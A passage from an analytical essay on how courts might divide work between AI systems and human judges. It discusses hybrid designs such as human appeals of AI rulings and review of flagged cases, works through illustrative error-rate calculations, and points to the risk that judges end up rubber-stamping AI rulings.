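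In the supplier's case, software could count the days and leave the judge to interpret the email, but someone also has to find the email. If software does the search and misses it, that omission still decides the case before the judge begins. Dividing the work cleanly between software and judge wouldn't remove that risk, but it would force the court to test the search as if nobody would ever check it, which would be a considerable improvement.

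A complete ban on shared work would also give up proven gains, such as those law students made when they checked default judgments with an AI assistant. It would rule out the confirmation tree too, even though the judge in that design never sees the AI's answer and so can't come to rely on it. The case for a clean division of work is strongest where judges review finished AI drafts in bulk, because the evidence that people catch errors is weakest there.

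In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) give a reason why any line between human and AI work may move. They distinguish equitable justice, in which judges use discretion and moral judgment in individual cases, from codified justice, which applies standard procedures to everyone. Codified justice is older than AI, as a Jotwell review of the paper notes, but Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to strengthen it by offering speed and at least the appearance of impartiality. As people come to value uniform rulings more, an AI judge will look better to them.

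They consider dividing the labour between human and AI judges, but think this would bring problems of its own. Their theory suggests that one problem would be litigants comparing the two systems. If a court gave debt claims to AI and kept evictions for human judges, tenants and landlords might ask after five years why they wait eight months for rulings that differ from judge to judge, while debtors get consistent ones in a day. To keep evictions with human judges, the court would have to explain what their discretion is for and give them enough time to use it.

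Re and Solow-Niederman put more hope in governments shaping the market for AI justice than in any single division of work between humans and AI. Brazil's courts do some of this by building their own tools. Los Angeles is testing a product from a small company that a larger one has since agreed to buy, so a private supplier will have much of the control over how the tool changes.

### What would make each argument fail

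| Argument | What it depends on | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| An AI alone will beat any hybrid | AI accuracy | The AI stays below the threshold, or its errors are ones that judges easily catch |
| New questions and hard moral choices need people | AI accuracy | AI handles them as well as respected appeal judges do |
| Backlogs will squeeze out real review | Cost | Courts get more judges, or the parties do most of the checking |
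| Assistance only disguises automation | Cost | Judges with realistic caseloads are shown to catch most errors |
| Litigants want a human judge | Public acceptance | People trust AI rulings that come with a hearing and reasons |
| A human must sign | Law | Lawmakers change the rule, or disputes leave the courts |

These conditions affect one another. If a court published good evidence that its AI was more accurate than its judges, the experiments suggest that many people would find the AI's rulings fairer, and lawmakers would then have less reason to keep requiring a judge's signature. The barriers to full automation could therefore fall fairly quickly after years in place. But one badly handled scandal might reduce trust and persuade lawmakers to require more human review than courts can afford.

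Cost favors automation almost everywhere, and AI accuracy has mostly been rising. Public acceptance and law are the main forces keeping humans involved, but neither gives a court much reason to ensure that the human does anything.

### Where courts could settle

One hybrid that might last is an AI that decides cases first, with a human judge hearing appeals. Estonia became the standard example after a 2019 magazine article reported that a team there was building such a system for claims of up to €7,000. *Cyborg Justice* repeats the report, as do Chen and colleagues, but Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing an AI judge. Germany's computerised payment orders are closer to a working model, although neither a human nor an AI examines the merits of a claim before the debtor objects.

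Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, and that appeals come from 30% of the people who wrongly lost and 5% of those who rightly lost. A judge receives 550 appeals, and reading a 200-page file for each takes about 1,830 hours, or roughly a year of her time. If she is right 95% of the time, she corrects 57 wrong rulings and wrongly reverses about 25 correct ones, leaving about 168 wrong. In the earlier example, a judge who spent the same year glancing at all 10,000 drafts left 198 wrong.

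The comparison depends heavily on her skill. If she were right only 80% of the time, appeals would raise the number of wrong rulings to 250. And 140 of the original mistakes would never reach her, probably including many that hurt people without lawyers.

These appeals would also have to work differently from ordinary ones. If an appeal court deferred to an AI's findings of fact as it does to a trial judge's, it might uphold a ruling that no one had acknowledged the supplier's debt, even though the AI had overlooked page 170. The appeal judge would have to decide the case afresh, without help from the same model.

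A court could also keep human judges for the cases the AI flags as doubtful. Suppose the AI is right in 960 of 1,000 cases, and that it flags 100 as doubtful and gets 75 of those right. If the court uses the confirmation tree for the doubtful cases, with judges who are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, it gets 88 of them right and 973 right overall, with 135 human decisions. Using the tree for all 1,000 cases would take 1,224 human decisions and produce 947 correct rulings. So the court can still benefit from its judges after the AI has passed the 94% threshold.

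The gain nearly disappears if doubtful cases are hard for people too. If judges get 65% of them right, the court decides 76 of the 100 cases correctly, one more than the AI alone. The AI's confidence also has to be low in the cases it is likely to get wrong. An AI that overlooked the email would probably give a very high confidence that the supplier had sued too late.

Courts could also offer a choice between an AI judge and a human one, as Lat suggests for minor cases. This would respect people who value a human hearing without burdening those who don't. But consent means little if the AI would rule tomorrow and the human in two years. The court would have to keep the wait for a human judge reasonably short, and doing so would look increasingly expensive as fewer people chose one.

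Guise-Rübe, the president of a German district court, expects apps to settle many disputes over matters such as dismissals, neighbours and wrong utility bills before they reach a court. He calls this the "zero instance", a level below the lowest court, and thinks Germany could need a third fewer judges by 2035, according to Tech Europe's *One third fewer judges*. Judges would then keep full control of their own cases while software settled most disputes elsewhere. Some developers Floudas met at a 2025 legal hackathon imagined something more extreme, with a human supreme court overseeing machines at every level below it.

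The easiest arrangement for a court to settle into is one where a judge signs nearly all of the AI's rulings. It costs little and satisfies most of the legal rules, and people in the experiments found even minimal review fair. The judge's rulings are about as accurate as the AI's because she seldom changes what it decides. A court can reach this arrangement without a vote or an announcement. Leaving it would be harder, because the court would have to either pay for judges to read the files or tell the public that they don't.
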